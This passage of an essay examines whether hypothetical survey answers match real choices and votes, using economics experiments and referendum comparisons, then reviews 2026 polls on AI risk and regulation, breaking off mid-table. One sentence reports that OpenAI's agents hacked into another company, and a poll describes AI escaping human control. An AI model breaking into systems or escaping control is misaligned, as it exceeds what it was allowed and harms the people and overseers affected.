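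Glenn Harrison and colleagues objected in 2005 that participants had faced small prizes before large ones, so the order of the tasks could explain part of the rise in caution. Holt and Laury ran new sessions without that sequence and again found that caution increased with the size of real prizes but not with the size of hypothetical ones. If this carries over to AI, people would accept more risk in a survey than they would in a real choice.

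Other experiments on uncertain rewards have found less of a difference between imaginary and real choices. Haghani and colleagues describe several that measured how quickly a reward loses its appeal as it becomes less likely or more delayed. For money, imaginary and real choices were generally consistent. For cigarettes, though, uncertainty and delay put smokers off more when the cigarettes might be real. The pattern that Holt and Laury found therefore does not hold for all imaginary gambles, though it is worrying that it appeared when the prizes were large.

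### Choices that harm other people

Saying yes to the AI programme would expose everyone else to the risk too. In 2012, Oriel FeldmanHall and colleagues studied a smaller choice that also affected someone else, in which people could either keep money or spare another person an electric shock. Participants kept more of the money when the shocks were real than when they were imaginary. In a related study, the gap narrowed when the team gave people more information about the imaginary situation.

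In a 2018 study by Dries Bostyn and colleagues, people could let five mice receive a shock or redirect it to a single mouse. Those who believed they were facing live mice redirected the shock more often than those who only imagined the situation. When the choice was real, people in both experiments were more willing to cause harm in return for something they valued. So a survey about AI might overstate how many people would refuse to gamble with other people's lives.

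By contrast, when Rimma Teper and colleagues asked people to predict whether they would cheat on a mathematics task, people who really took the task cheated significantly less than predicted. Haghani and colleagues note the stark contrast with the electric shock findings. Before guessing the direction of the bias, a researcher would have to decide whether the AI programme is more like cheating for a better score or hurting someone for money.

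A much older study shows how much a stated refusal can differ from actual behaviour. In the early 1930s, as Bishop and Heberlein recount, the sociologist Richard LaPiere wrote to 251 American hotels, restaurants and similar businesses that a Chinese guest had already visited, asking whether they would accept Chinese guests. Only one of the 251 had refused service during the visit, but 91% of the 128 that replied to the letter said no.

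The people who answered the letters may not have been the ones who met the guests, and refusing a category of people by post is easier than turning away a polite couple at the door. The second problem also applies to a survey that asks about "AI that could kill everyone", which is a category too. People might refuse it in the survey but accept a particular product that added a small part of the risk, if the product had convenient features and nobody mentioned extinction.

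### What people will accept for a small risk of death

Economists estimate the value of a statistical life from both surveys and wages. Comparing the two is the closest thing to a test of whether people accurately report how they trade money for a risk of dying. When Ikuho Kochi, Bryan Hubbell and Randall Kramer pooled estimates of both kinds in 2006, the average from surveys was much lower than the average from wages. If people had exaggerated how much they would pay for safety, the survey average would have been higher.

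The comparison is imperfect because the two kinds of study cover different people and different risks. Wages reflect the decisions of people who took dangerous jobs, while a survey might ask a retired teacher about road barriers. The wage figures could also be wrong, since dangerous jobs differ from safe ones in other ways too, and workers may misjudge how dangerous their jobs are.

An experiment with food suggests the opposite. Keiko Aoki and colleagues gave people information about the taste of products and the health risks of additives. The taste information had more effect on people who had to buy and eat the food, while the health information had more effect on people who only imagined doing so. In the AI example, people might think mostly about the risk of extinction during a survey, but find the extra income more tempting once they could actually get it.

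### Which way the answer to the example question leans

The two best-known patterns would bias survey answers in opposite directions. Overstating what they would pay for safety would make people look more cautious than they are, while understating their risk aversion would make them look less cautious.

Jones's formula can show both effects in one person. A woman whose real choices would fit a risk aversion of 3 and a value of life of $10 million would accept at most a 0.9% risk of extinction for the bargain in the example, so she would reject the programme at 1%. The table shows what happens if she answers a survey as if her life were worth twice as much, as if her risk aversion were 2, or both. The sizes of both errors are invented for illustration.

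| Situation | Risk aversion | Value of life | Highest acceptable risk | Answer at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real choice | 3 | $10 million | 0.9% | No |
| Survey, overstating the value of safety | 3 | $20 million | 0.45% | No |
| Survey, understating risk aversion | 2 | $10 million | 1.8% | Yes |
| Survey, making both errors | 2 | $20 million | 0.9% | No |

Lower risk aversion raises a respondent's limit because it makes the extra income more valuable to her. If she makes both errors, they cancel out and her answer is correct by luck. If either error were slightly larger, her answer would be too cautious or too bold, and the researcher would see only that answer.

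The same uncertainty affects the whole sample. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 people take a survey in which 15 say they would accept a risk of up to 0.2%, 25 up to 0.7%, 30 up to 1.5% and 30 up to 5%. At a 1% risk, 60 of them say yes. If the survey made everyone look twice as cautious as they are, their real limits would be double these figures, and 85 would vote for the programme. Only 30 would if it made everyone look twice as bold, because their real limits would be half these figures. Both errors are about the size of the average bias that Penn and Hu found in studies of payment, so a researcher who doesn't know which one applies can't say which side would win.

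Positive biases outnumber negative ones in the literature mainly because economists have mostly studied people paying for things they want, so counting studies cannot settle the direction of the bias in the example question. That question offers people money, exposes them to something they want to avoid, and involves harm to others. For each of these features, there is less evidence, and it points in both directions.

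### From small stakes to extinction

Most of these experiments involve sums a participant could earn in a day. This matters especially for risk aversion, because the coefficient in Jones's formula applies to lifetime consumption. A person with $200,000 and a coefficient of 3 should pay less than a tenth of a cent to avoid a coin toss for $10, and only about 17 cents to avoid one for $150. Someone who is much more cautious than that in a laboratory has some other reason, perhaps a dislike of losing. Holt and Laury's experiments therefore show that people can seem less cautious than they are when the stakes are imaginary, but not that a respondent's coefficient would rise from 2 to 3 if the AI programme were real.

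Participants also know that nothing terrible can happen to them, because experimenters often supply the money at risk and cannot ethically expose anyone to a real chance of death. Workers do accept such a chance, but a roofer's wage premium does not compensate for the risk of an event that would kill everyone.

People's choices can also change after the decision. Jorge Araña and Carmelo León used a choice experiment to predict market shares in a study of how much customers care about companies' social responsibility. The predictions were very accurate for the early periods, but the experiment could not reproduce later changes in the real market. Similarly, a survey could correctly forecast a first vote on AI and still be useless as a guide to opinion five years later, when the country might have higher incomes or might have had a serious accident.

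The experiments show that hypothetical answers don't always exaggerate. They also suggest which features of a real choice could shift people's answers, and one of these, the immediacy of the unpleasant outcome, may be missing from a real decision about AI. The participants who paid more to avoid the unpleasant food could see it, and the drivers were sitting in traffic. For a voter in a binding referendum on the AI programme, the danger would be about as vivid as it was in the survey. The empathy gap might then add little bias to a forecast of the vote, because people would be equally bad at imagining extinction in both settings.

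## Whether believing that an answer counts brings it into line with real votes

According to the incentive view, people who think their answers might count will vote as they would in a binding referendum, however small their chance of affecting the result. Most experiments on hypothetical bias cannot test this prediction because they compare a real choice with one that everybody knows is imaginary.

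Some economists had hoped that a survey could get truthful answers just by copying the format of a referendum. Cummings, Elliott and colleagues (1997) tested this in *Are Hypothetical Referenda Incentive Compatible?* and rejected it, because people in their experiments voted yes more often when the vote was imaginary. The result is consistent with Carson and Groves's theory, in which the format has no effect unless something depends on the vote, so researchers needed votes that might count to test the theory itself.

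### Votes with a chance of counting

Researchers also needed to know whether people vote for what they want when a vote is binding. In one kind of experiment, the researcher privately tells each participant how much she will receive if a proposal passes. If she would receive $7 and everyone would have to pay $5, she would gain $2 and should vote yes. Poe and Vossler (2009), in *Consequentiality and contingent values*, combined four such studies and found that 556 of 603 votes, or 92%, matched the participant's own interest. Most of the other 47 votes involved small gains or losses, and some people may have voted against their own interest to help the rest of the group. A group of university students in Northern Ireland voted in their own interest less consistently, even when $2 was at stake, and Poe and Vossler could not explain why.

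In April 2001, Carson and colleagues recruited visitors to a sports-card show in Tucson, Arizona. Each group voted on whether everyone in the room should pay $10 for a ticket stub from the game in which the baseball player Cal Ripken Jr. broke the record for consecutive games played. For some groups, the majority vote was binding. For others, if the majority voted yes, the experimenter rolled a ten-sided die to decide whether the result would take effect. One group knew the vote was imaginary. Craig Landry and John List held similar votes on a ticket stub from an American football game in which Barry Sanders reached a career milestone. The table gives the share voting yes.

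| Chance that a yes result would take effect | Ripken ticket at $10 | Sanders ticket at $5 | Sanders ticket at $10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 45.8% | 33% | 19% |
| 80% | 41.3% | not tested | not tested |
| 50% | 48.1% | 32% | 20% |
| 20% | 44.0% | not tested | not tested |
| 0% | 60.3% | 84% | 75% |

Support hardly changed as the chance that a vote would count fell from 100% to 20%, then jumped when the chance reached zero. This is good evidence for the theory, because if people simply cared less about accuracy as the stakes shrank, support should have risen gradually. But the size of the jump was unpredictable. It was about 15 points for the Ripken ticket and more than 50 for the Sanders ticket, although both were sports souvenirs offered to similar people.

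The groups in the Ripken votes were small. The difference between the groups with a 20% and a 100% chance has a margin of error of about 17 points either way, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. A 20% chance is also far greater than the influence a survey respondent could expect to have on national policy. The figures come from a 2004 draft of work that Carson and colleagues published in 2014.

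In an earlier test, Ronald Cummings and Laura Taylor varied the chance that a vote on the booklets for New Mexico would be binding. Support changed with that chance, contrary to the theory. Carson and colleagues suspected that participants expected someone to fund the booklets in another way. They could not check this, but they could create the same incentive in Tucson. In two further groups, a yes result guaranteed everyone a Ripken ticket, and the die decided only whether they had to pay for it. Support was 58% when the chance of paying was 80%, and 71% when it was 20%.

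People in the last group were really voting on a ticket with an expected price of $2, so unsurprisingly more of them said yes. The result still shows that people vote on what they expect to happen, which may differ from the price in the question.

### Votes that serve as advice

Survey respondents usually learn at most that officials will receive the results, not what the officials will do with them. Christian Vossler and Mary Evans recreated this situation with students who voted on whether everyone in the group should pay for a recycling container in a university classroom, at a cost of between $1 and $8 each. One group's vote was binding and another's was hypothetical. The organizers told a third group that they would treat its votes as advice, and that more yes votes would make the container more likely.

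According to Poe and Vossler, willingness to pay was about twice as high in the imaginary vote as in the binding one. The advisory and binding votes did not differ significantly, so a vague promise of influence was enough to bring answers into line with real votes. The students had good reason to believe the promise, because the people making it were in the room and could buy the container themselves.

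In Quebec, Vossler and colleagues tested a more remote form of influence. They recruited 220 people, mostly through the mailing lists of a university and a food-research institute. Each person voted on 12 proposals to plant rows of trees on farmland, at a cost of C$10 to C$75 per person. Three groups voted with real money under different rules, and their votes led to three plantings. A fourth group voted without any real payment, but knew that the researchers would share the results with a government agency.

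The three groups with real money placed statistically indistinguishable values on the trees, even though one of them did not learn until afterwards how its votes would be used. The fourth group valued the trees more highly. On average, its members would pay C$59.63 for a typical roadside planting, 32% more than the C$45.05 in one of the groups with real money.

After the voting, Vossler and colleagues asked people how far they believed that public authorities would take their choices into account, on a scale from "not at all" to "very strongly". In the fourth group, 30 of the 55 people answered "moderately" or higher. When the analysis included only those 30, the fourth group no longer differed significantly from the groups with real money.

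This is encouraging for surveys, but it doesn't quite fit the theory. The theory predicts that people who expect to have any influence, even a weak one, will answer truthfully, so the values should be the same at every level above "not at all". Only one person in the fourth group chose "not at all", so the 24 who chose "weakly" or "very weakly" must account for most of the gap. The study's statistical model implies that a person who answered "not at all" would value the typical planting at about C$81, compared with C$56 for "moderately" and C$39 for "very strongly". The model assumes a straight line, so it could not have detected a sudden step, and the last figure is mostly extrapolation.

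Vossler and colleagues partly attribute the gap between stated and real values to never having told respondents how a future government programme would collect the money. Respondents who expected voluntary donations had less reason to be careful about saying yes. The researchers think a compulsory tax might have brought the stated values closer to the real ones.

### Surveys compared with ballots

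Controlled experiments show what changes people's votes, but participants cast those votes in a room with a researcher present. A few economists have instead surveyed a town's residents and compared their answers with the result of the town's referendum.

The village of North Scituate, Rhode Island, was considering a public water supply. Robert Johnston carried out a survey to help a village committee decide whether there was enough support to justify an official referendum, so the answers could influence what happened next. The village then held the referendum, with the water supply estimated to cost $250 per household per quarter. Poe and Vossler report that 45.7% voted yes, compared with 48.4% at that price in the survey, a difference well within the margin of error. *Validating Hypothetical Surveys Using Binding Public Referenda*, a working paper on such a comparison, also reports no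 evidence of hypothetical bias.

Vossler and Kerkvliet (2003), in *A criterion validity test of the contingent valuation method*, studied a referendum in Corvallis, Oregon, on raising property taxes to improve the riverfront. They included only respondents who had voted according to official records, since a survey could otherwise differ from the referendum result just because some supporters of the tax stayed home. But the referendum was already approaching when they ran the survey, so it resembled an opinion poll taken during a campaign.

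*Externally validating contingent valuation* reports that a survey about another Corvallis vote, on buying open space, matched the ballot closely only if the researchers counted "undecided" as no. Suppose 40% of people accept the AI programme in the example question, 30% reject it and 30% are undecided. Support is 40% if the researcher counts the undecided as noes, and 57% if the researcher leaves them out. In Corvallis, a no kept taxes and land as they were, which is a natural choice for someone in doubt. But someone unsure about AI might see stopping a programme already under way as the bigger change, and vote yes.

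The most informative comparison comes from Middleborough, Massachusetts, where voters decided in November 2010 whether to pay a property-tax surcharge for conservation, recreation and similar local purposes. Supporters had kept quiet about the proposal to avoid provoking opposition, so Vossler and Watson (2013), in *Understanding the consequences of consequentiality*, could survey people before most of them knew a referendum was coming. Only 6% of the first wave of respondents had heard about it.

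The researchers also asked respondents whether officials would take the survey into account. About a fifth chose the lowest of five answers, that officials would not. The table uses results from *The role of consequentiality in the external validation of stated preference methods*, Vossler and Watson's slides on the study. The last column gives the average difference between survey and ballot across the town's six voting precincts.

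| Group | Share voting yes | Average error by precinct |
|---|---|---|
| Actual ballot | 53.5% | not applicable |
| All survey respondents | 50.7% | 6.0 points |
| Those who thought the survey might count | 57.4% | 3.9 points |
| Those who thought it would not count | 25.6% | 29.6 points |

People who thought the survey would not count were much less likely to vote yes. In Tucson, by contrast, a hypothetical vote raised support. A researcher who expected the same in Middleborough would have lowered the figure of 50.7% and ended up further from the real result.

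Vossler and Watson recommend considering whether respondents believe their answers count when interpreting a survey. Leaving out people who thought the survey would not count improved the match with real votes within precincts, but it made the town-wide estimate slightly worse, moving it from 2.8 points too low to 3.9 points too high. Neither error is statistically significant, but the town-wide figures alone would give no reason to prefer the smaller sample.

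The respondents left out for dismissing the survey were voters too, and their ballots are part of the 53.5%. If the other respondents voted as they had said they would, and the sample was typical of the town's voters, about 38% of those left out must have voted yes in the referendum. The margin of error is wide, but the figure suggests that they were less willing to pay the tax than their neighbours even in the real vote, so their survey answers may have been partly sincere.

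### Measuring the belief, and looking for a threshold

Researchers usually measure perceived consequentiality with a single question after the vote. If the theory is right, votes should differ between respondents who think their answer has no influence and those who think it has any, but should not vary with how much influence the second group perceives.

*What Are the Consequences of Consequentiality?* (Herriges, Kling and colleagues, 2010) looked for this threshold in a survey about improving the water in an Iowa lake. Respondents rated the survey's likely effect on policy from 1 ("no effect at all") to 5 (a definite effect). According to Poe and Vossler, willingness to pay was similar among people who chose 2 or higher, but people who chose 1 differed from them. The table compares the three surveys that used such a scale.

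| Survey | Scale | Share choosing the lowest answer | Where the researchers found a dividing line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa lake | 1 to 5 | Under 7% | Between 1 and 2 |
| Middleborough | 1 to 5 | 19% | Between 1 and 2 |
| Quebec, group without real payment | 1 to 6 | 2% | Between 3 and 4 |

Two of the three results support the threshold, but the Iowa study had no real payments to compare with the answers. It found that people with different degrees of belief gave similar values, and those values could all be wrong by a similar amount.

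The words on the scale may also mean different things to different people. One respondent might choose "very weakly" because she thinks officials will glance at the results, and another because "not at all" sounds rude. If the second respondent expects no influence, the researcher has put her on the wrong side of the threshold. A scale from 1 to 5 cannot show whether a respondent thinks her chance of influence is one in a hundred or one in a billion.

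In the AI example, the result could depend on which respondents are excluded. Suppose three groups are equal in size, and support is 30% among people who expect their answers to have no influence, 70% among those who expect a weak influence and 50% among the rest. Excluding only the first group gives 60% support, while excluding the first two gives 50%. The Iowa result would justify excluding only the first group, and the Quebec result would justify excluding both.

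### Beliefs that pull in different directions

People who thought the authorities would listen gave lower values in Quebec but were more likely to vote yes in Middleborough. A possible explanation comes from Poland, where Zawojska and colleagues separated two beliefs. People who believed the survey would have influence were willing to pay more, while people who believed they would be charged were willing to pay less.

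Respondents may become more enthusiastic if they take a question about whether officials will listen to mean that the trees will really be planted, and more careful if they take it to mean that they will be billed. Which effect is stronger could differ between surveys. So if respondents who believe their answers count give higher values, a researcher cannot tell whether those answers are more truthful or only more hopeful.

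In the AI example, where people would accept a risk instead of paying a bill, a survey could convince them that a ministry will read the results. They might then take the extra income more seriously without becoming any more convinced that the programme could kill them. Support would rise, and the researcher might wrongly conclude that people were answering more honestly.

People are also not randomly sorted into believers and doubters, a problem that Patrick Lloyd-Smith, Wiktor Adamowicz and Diane Dupont examined in 2019. People who favour a policy may be more inclined to say that a survey about it matters, perhaps because they trust the government or hope that it will listen. If so, comparing believers with doubters partly compares supporters with opponents.

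Suppose 60 of 100 people accept the AI programme in a survey and would vote for it in a real referendum. If 45 of those 60 think the survey matters, but only 20 of the 40 opponents do, a researcher who keeps only the people who think it matters will report support of 69%. The correction will have created an error of 9 points even though every answer was honest. This could plausibly happen in surveys about AI, since someone who thinks governments and technology companies ignore the public has a reason both to oppose the programme and to regard the survey as pointless.

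Vossler and colleagues tested for this problem in Quebec and found no sign of it, but the relevant group had only 55 members. They also asked the question after people had voted, so voting yes may have made the survey seem more important.

Random assignment solves part of the problem. A researcher can give a randomly chosen half of the sample a consequentiality script, a passage that tells respondents who will receive the results and how those results might affect a decision. The two halves should contain similar shares of supporters and opponents, so any difference in their answers can be attributed to the script. Haghani and colleagues list such scripts among the methods for reducing bias before a choice, and questions about perceived influence among the methods for adjusting answers afterwards.

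The script has to be believable, and it should be true. Johnston could honestly tell people in North Scituate that a committee wanted their views. To say the same about a national AI programme, a researcher needs an official who has agreed to consider the results. Even then, the script might do more to strengthen respondents' belief that their answers will influence the decision than their belief that they will have to pay.

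Poe and Vossler suggest that cheap-talk scripts may work partly by persuading people that accurate answers are important, and not only by warning them about their own bias. That could lead more people to think the survey counts. A script for an AI risk survey that opens with an admission that the answer will not decide anything could weaken that belief.

### When people believe the survey but doubt the policy

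A respondent can be sure that a government will read her answer and still doubt that it will deliver what it promises. Sun, in *Shaded Truth under Consequential Risk*, argues that such people reasonably understate what a policy would be worth to them if it worked. For someone who is neither drawn to risk nor averse to it, the relationship is:

stated value = value if the policy works × perceived probability that it works

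If a woman values a clean lake at $100 but thinks there is only a 60% chance that the government will clean it, she should state a value of $60. Researchers often remove low answers from people who distrust the government, treating those answers as protests. Sun argues for keeping them and estimating the doubt separately.

The formula has to change for the AI example, because people may doubt the benefit but not the danger. The man who values the extra income at $150,000 and the harm from a 1% risk of death at $100,000 would accept the bargain as the survey describes it. But if he thinks there is a 60% chance that the income will reach people like him, it is worth only $90,000 to him, and he should vote no. Persuading him that the ministry will read his answer does not help, because his doubt is about the money. It may even make him more determined to vote no.

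To interpret a respondent's answer, a researcher would have to ask how likely he thinks the income and the catastrophe each are, and whether he expects his answer to influence the decision. Someone who doubts the danger more than the income would accept a bargain that he would refuse if he believed the stated terms.

### Accurate answers without consequences

A Swiss study is harder to reconcile with the view that people need incentives to answer accurately. Some Swiss municipalities used to decide by referendum which foreign residents could become citizens, and voters received an official description of each applicant. In 2015 the political scientists Jens Hainmueller, Dominik Hangartner and Teppei Yamamoto compared the results of these votes with a survey in which people judged descriptions of imaginary applicants, so their answers had no effect on anyone's citizenship.

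Researchers measured how much each characteristic, such as an applicant's country of origin, raised or lowered support. The survey results were close to those of the real votes. They were closest when people compared two applicants side by side, with estimated effects within about 2 percentage points of the real ones on average.

Incentive theory allows that people may answer accurately even when nothing depends on their answers. If they do, consequentiality isn't necessary for a useful survey. Sceptics who think the answers express only a general attitude towards immigration also have to explain why those answers reproduce the weight that voters gave to each of several characteristics.

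The match has limits, because Hainmueller and his co-authors tested only whether the survey identified the characteristics that made an applicant more or less popular. A survey could do this well and still greatly overstate the share of applicants whom voters would approve, much as people in the steak experiment exaggerated how likely they were to buy a steak at all. Naturalization votes also cost voters no money directly, so respondents had no bill to overlook. In Quebec, the survey exaggerated even the differences between options. People who were not paying valued each extra metre of trees about 60% more than people in one of the paying groups.

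Side-by-side comparisons could still be useful in surveys about AI. Respondents might choose between a programme that raises incomes by 50% with a 1% risk of extinction and one that raises them by 20% with a 0.1% risk. If the Swiss result carried over, the answers would show how people weigh income against risk when they have to choose a programme, but not whether they would accept either one.

### What the tested votes had in common

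The tests that compared consequential surveys with real payments or ballots mostly concerned local benefits that people could picture. Students knew what a recycling container was, and residents of Middleborough already used parks and drank the town's water. The Ripken ticket stub was unfamiliar to almost everyone who voted on it, but it was still far easier to understand than a 1% chance of extinction.

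The costs were also manageable, ranging from $1 for a recycling container to $250 a quarter for water in North Scituate. The water charge would be a serious expense for some households but would not threaten their lives. People who regretted their vote would have lost some money or gone without a benefit. Unlike the AI example, none of these votes offered people money to accept a danger. Votes on hazardous technology are a closer comparison.

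It was also clear who would carry out the decision. The experimenters had the ticket stubs with them, and a town can collect a property tax from everyone who owns a house there. No government can guarantee that extra income from AI will arrive on schedule or that the risk will be 1%.

Much of this evidence comes from a small group of researchers. Vossler worked on the recycling, Quebec, Middleborough and first Corvallis studies, and co-wrote the review with Poe. Johnston's survey and the Iowa study are useful partly because other researchers conducted them.

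Vossler and colleagues advise caution about hotly debated subjects, where people have entrenched political views or question policymakers' motives. They think respondents may have stronger beliefs in such cases about what they could achieve by voting against their real preference. Few people in Quebec had a political stake in the number of rows of trees beside a road. In a survey on AI, someone who expects a large yes vote to weaken regulation could reject a programme she would otherwise accept, and she would have more reason to do so the more influence she thought the survey had.

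## What AI risk surveys have asked, and what depended on the answers

Five polls of Americans about AI appeared between mid-September and early October 2026. Over the summer OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had hacked into another company, and in September a researcher quit Anthropic over fears for humanity's survival. The pollsters asked how fast AI should develop, how worried people were, and whether safety mattered more than leading the world. Judging by the published accounts, none asked people to accept a stated chance of catastrophe in return for a stated benefit, as the example question does.

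### Slow down, pause or stop

Blaze Media's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports a poll of Americans that Public First, a London research firm, ran for Politico. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* covers a poll by Reuters and Ipsos, and the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* covers one by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC. The other poll in the table comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). El Balad's *86% of Americans support imposing independent safety standards on AI companies*, a news report in Arabic, gives some of that poll's other figures.

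| Poll | Sample | What people chose between | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico/Public First, 13–15 September | 2,064 adults | Pausing AI development to reduce the risks, or continuing | Pause 48%, continue 31%, don't know 22% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, to 20 September | 1,277 adults | Calling a slowdown good or bad | Good 55%, bad 13%, the rest unsure or silent |
| Quinnipiac, published 30 September | US adults | Four speeds for AI companies | Stop until safety can be evaluated 30%, slow down 47%, same pace 14%, faster 5% |
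| AP-NORC, published in October | US adults | Three descriptions of the current pace | Too fast 64%, about right 27%, too slow 8% |

In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% called a slowdown good, while 77% in the Quinnipiac poll wanted to slow down or stop. Most of the difference comes from people who took no side. Almost a third of the Reuters/Ipsos sample were unsure or did not answer, compared with about 4% of Quinnipiac's. Among those who did take a side, 81% favoured slowing down in the Reuters/Ipsos poll and 80% favoured slowing or stopping in the Quinnipiac poll.

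A pause is less popular, with 61% support among people who took a side in the Politico poll. In the Quinnipiac poll, 30% chose the closest option, stopping until safety could be evaluated, but that poll also offered "slow down", which Politico's did not. If the two samples had the same views, about two in five of those who chose "slow down" would have chosen a pause had it been the only cautious option.

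CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) concludes from a YouGov poll of 2,051 adults, conducted from 16 to 18 September, that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. But three months earlier, AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found 63% in favour of banning more powerful systems, in a survey of 1,007 likely voters from online opt-in panels. The institute advocates "a more cautious path" in AI development, according to TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition*.

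The institute asked people to choose between two policies at a time. Under mandatory standards, companies would have to prevent extreme risks, such as AI that helps make biological weapons or escapes human control. A ban would apply to systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe. With no regulation, users would be responsible for illegal uses.

| Choice | First option | Second option | Not sure |
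|---|---|---|---|
| Standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Standards or a ban | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| A ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |

Support for the ban is 21% in one question and 63% in another. Fixed preferences would produce the same pattern, so the difference does not show that people make up their preferences during the survey. Someone who prefers standards to a ban and a ban to no regulation would reject the ban when standards are offered and choose it when the only alternative is no regulation. The three majorities fit this ranking.

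Similarly, 57% of respondents chose a ban on local data centres when the alternative was a data centre with no AI-specific rules, and 38% chose it when the alternative was a data centre with safeguards.

This is a serious problem for the example question, which names no alternative. According to the institute's figures, changing the alternative can move support for a policy by 42 points.

The institute also asked people whether they agreed with single statements, and 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they control it. But 66% preferred standards to a ban, so at least 48% must have given both answers if everyone answered both questions. They may have had good reasons, because the ban covered anything more powerful than today's systems and the standards also dealt with loss of control. Still, it is much easier to agree with a sensible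 precaution when nobody mentions its drawbacks or the government's alternatives.

Including or leaving out a middle option has a similar effect. The Australian philanthropic foundation Minderoo (2026) reports that 69% of Australians chose strict rules over minimal ones when it removed the "balanced" option. Some of them would presumably have chosen "balanced" if it had been offered.

### Safety or the lead

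Polls get steadier results when they set safety against speed or winning a race. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% said developing AI safely and responsibly was more important, and 23% said staying ahead of the world was. According to El Balad, 81% in a Quinnipiac poll put safety before leading in AI. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports that about 80% favored a careful approach and 20% favored rapid advancement in December 2025. In a Harris poll for Axios, described in The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025), 77% wanted companies to get AI right even if progress was slower, and 23% preferred rapid advances despite the errors.

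The sponsor does not seem to affect these results much. The AI Policy Institute, a campaign group, found 75% support for a "careful controlled approach" among both Democrats and Republicans in 2024, well within the range of the other polls. A Fox News survey, directed jointly by a Democratic and a Republican firm, found slightly more support for caution.

The agreement between these polls is good evidence that most Americans prefer caution. It doesn't show how much they would give up for it, because none of the questions specifies the size of the sacrifice. One voter might accept only a six-month delay, while another might let China take the lead permanently, and both would choose "safely and responsibly". Quinnipiac asked whether companies should meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 86% said yes. That question mentions a delay but not its length,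 so people could imagine anything from a week to a decade.

*Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) reports an April survey by the polling firm Change Research. Most voters preferred stricter AI rules even if the United States might lose its lead. But the word "might" left voters to judge how likely that loss was, so someone who thought the lead was safe could choose stricter rules without expecting to give anything up.

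People rate the lead in AI as more important when pollsters ask about it separately from safety. Pew Research Center (2026) asked in June how important it was for the United States to lead the world in AI, and 43% said extremely or very important, while 22% said not too important or not at all. In Quinnipiac's poll, 69% said it was important to compete with China. If 81% of the same people put safety before the lead, at least half must have given both answers. Those answers are consistent, because people can care about two things and rank one higher, but politicians could quote the two numbers to support opposite policies.

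### Choosing between invented policies

The Swiss survey on citizenship applicants was a conjoint experiment, in which the features of the invented options vary at random. Political scientists have since used the method on AI policies.

For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. People compared proposals for governing AI in the workplace, in policing and in war, after reading a balanced account of the benefits and risks. Each proposal favoured either innovation or safety, put either governments or technology firms in charge, and applied either nationally or internationally.

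People chose proposals that favoured safety about 56% of the time and proposals that favoured innovation about 44%, a gap of 12 percentage points. The gaps for the other two features were about a quarter as large. These percentages include many pairs in which both proposals had the same objective, so that feature could not decide the choice. If the researchers drew each feature independently, half of the pairs were like this, and people chose the proposal that favoured safety in about 62% of the pairs in which the objectives differed.

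That is a clear preference, but weaker than the 73% to 81% in the polls that set safety against speed or being in the lead. The countries and wording differ, so the exact gap means little. The preference may be weaker because respondents had to consider the regulator and the level of government at the same time, which makes it harder to give the answer that sounds responsible. It was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, modest in India, and not statistically significant in China.

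Lundgren and Tallberg deliberately used imaginary proposals so they could vary the features precisely. But they didn't attach quantities to "safety" and "innovation". To learn how much extra growth people would want for each additional 1% of risk, they would have needed to vary growth and risk as numbers.

They also found that people who considered AI riskier had a stronger preference for safety. This would be expected if people were weighing the danger, but it is not a scope test because the researchers did not assign the perceived risk. An existing dislike of technology companies might lead someone both to describe AI as dangerous and to choose the safety-oriented policy.

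### A survey with numbers in it

The question closest to the example comes from an Australian survey, the Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence, for which University of Queensland researchers surveyed 933 people in 2025. Michael Noetel, a psychologist on the research team, reports that half of the respondents would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) uses the survey to argue for stronger regulation.

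Taken literally, the bargain was very generous. A woman who expects to live another 40 years would expect to live another 60 if she accepted it and no catastrophe followed. A 1% risk of a catastrophe that killed everyone immediately would lower that only to 59.4 years. If she considered only her own expected lifespan, she should accept any risk below one in three.

Half of the sample still refused, so other considerations must have mattered to many people. They may have cared about future generations, objected to gambling with other people's lives, or doubted that AI would solve climate change. Some may not have noticed how small 1% is. These explanations have very different policy implications, and the 50% figure doesn't distinguish between them. Respondents may also have interpreted "catastrophic" differently. Noetel mentions biological weapons and nuclear strikes, and a respondent might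 have pictured the destruction of one city or the death of everyone.

Eighty per cent of the Australians also said they would support a ten-year delay in advanced AI if it cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority would support even a 50-year delay. The second question works as a partial scope test because the delay is five times as long. A 60-year-old who supports a 50-year delay is almost certainly giving up advanced AI for the rest of his life.

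But his vote is a sacrifice only if he wants advanced AI. Charles Lyons-Jones reports that in a separate survey by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, 64% said the risks of AI outweigh its benefits. Many of these people may lose nothing from a long delay, and would choose it even if it reduced the risk only from 5% to 4.9%. To work out how much risk each respondent would tolerate, the researchers would need to know what he or she expected to lose from a delay.

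The survey's best-known result is that 94% want AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, where a passenger's risk of dying is about 1 in 30 million per flight. Yet half of the sample did not refuse a 1% risk, which is 300,000 times greater, when it came with longer lives and a stable climate. If everyone answered both questions, at least 44% wanted aviation-level safety and still did not reject that bargain. The two answers are compatible, because people can hold a very high safety standard and lower it when a benefit is mentioned.

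This affects how well the survey supports Noetel's claim that AI poses "risks far exceeding what the public will tolerate". He compares the aviation standard with expert estimates of catastrophe that start at 2%. The aviation answer supports his claim for nearly everyone in the sample, but the 1% question supports it for only half.

### The surveys against the conditions for a truthful answer

The table compares the surveys with the conditions under which theory predicts truthful answers. For each survey, it covers the question closest to a decision, as the published accounts describe it.

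| Survey | Risk level stated | Cost, and who bears it | Decision-maker named | How answers could matter | Scope test |
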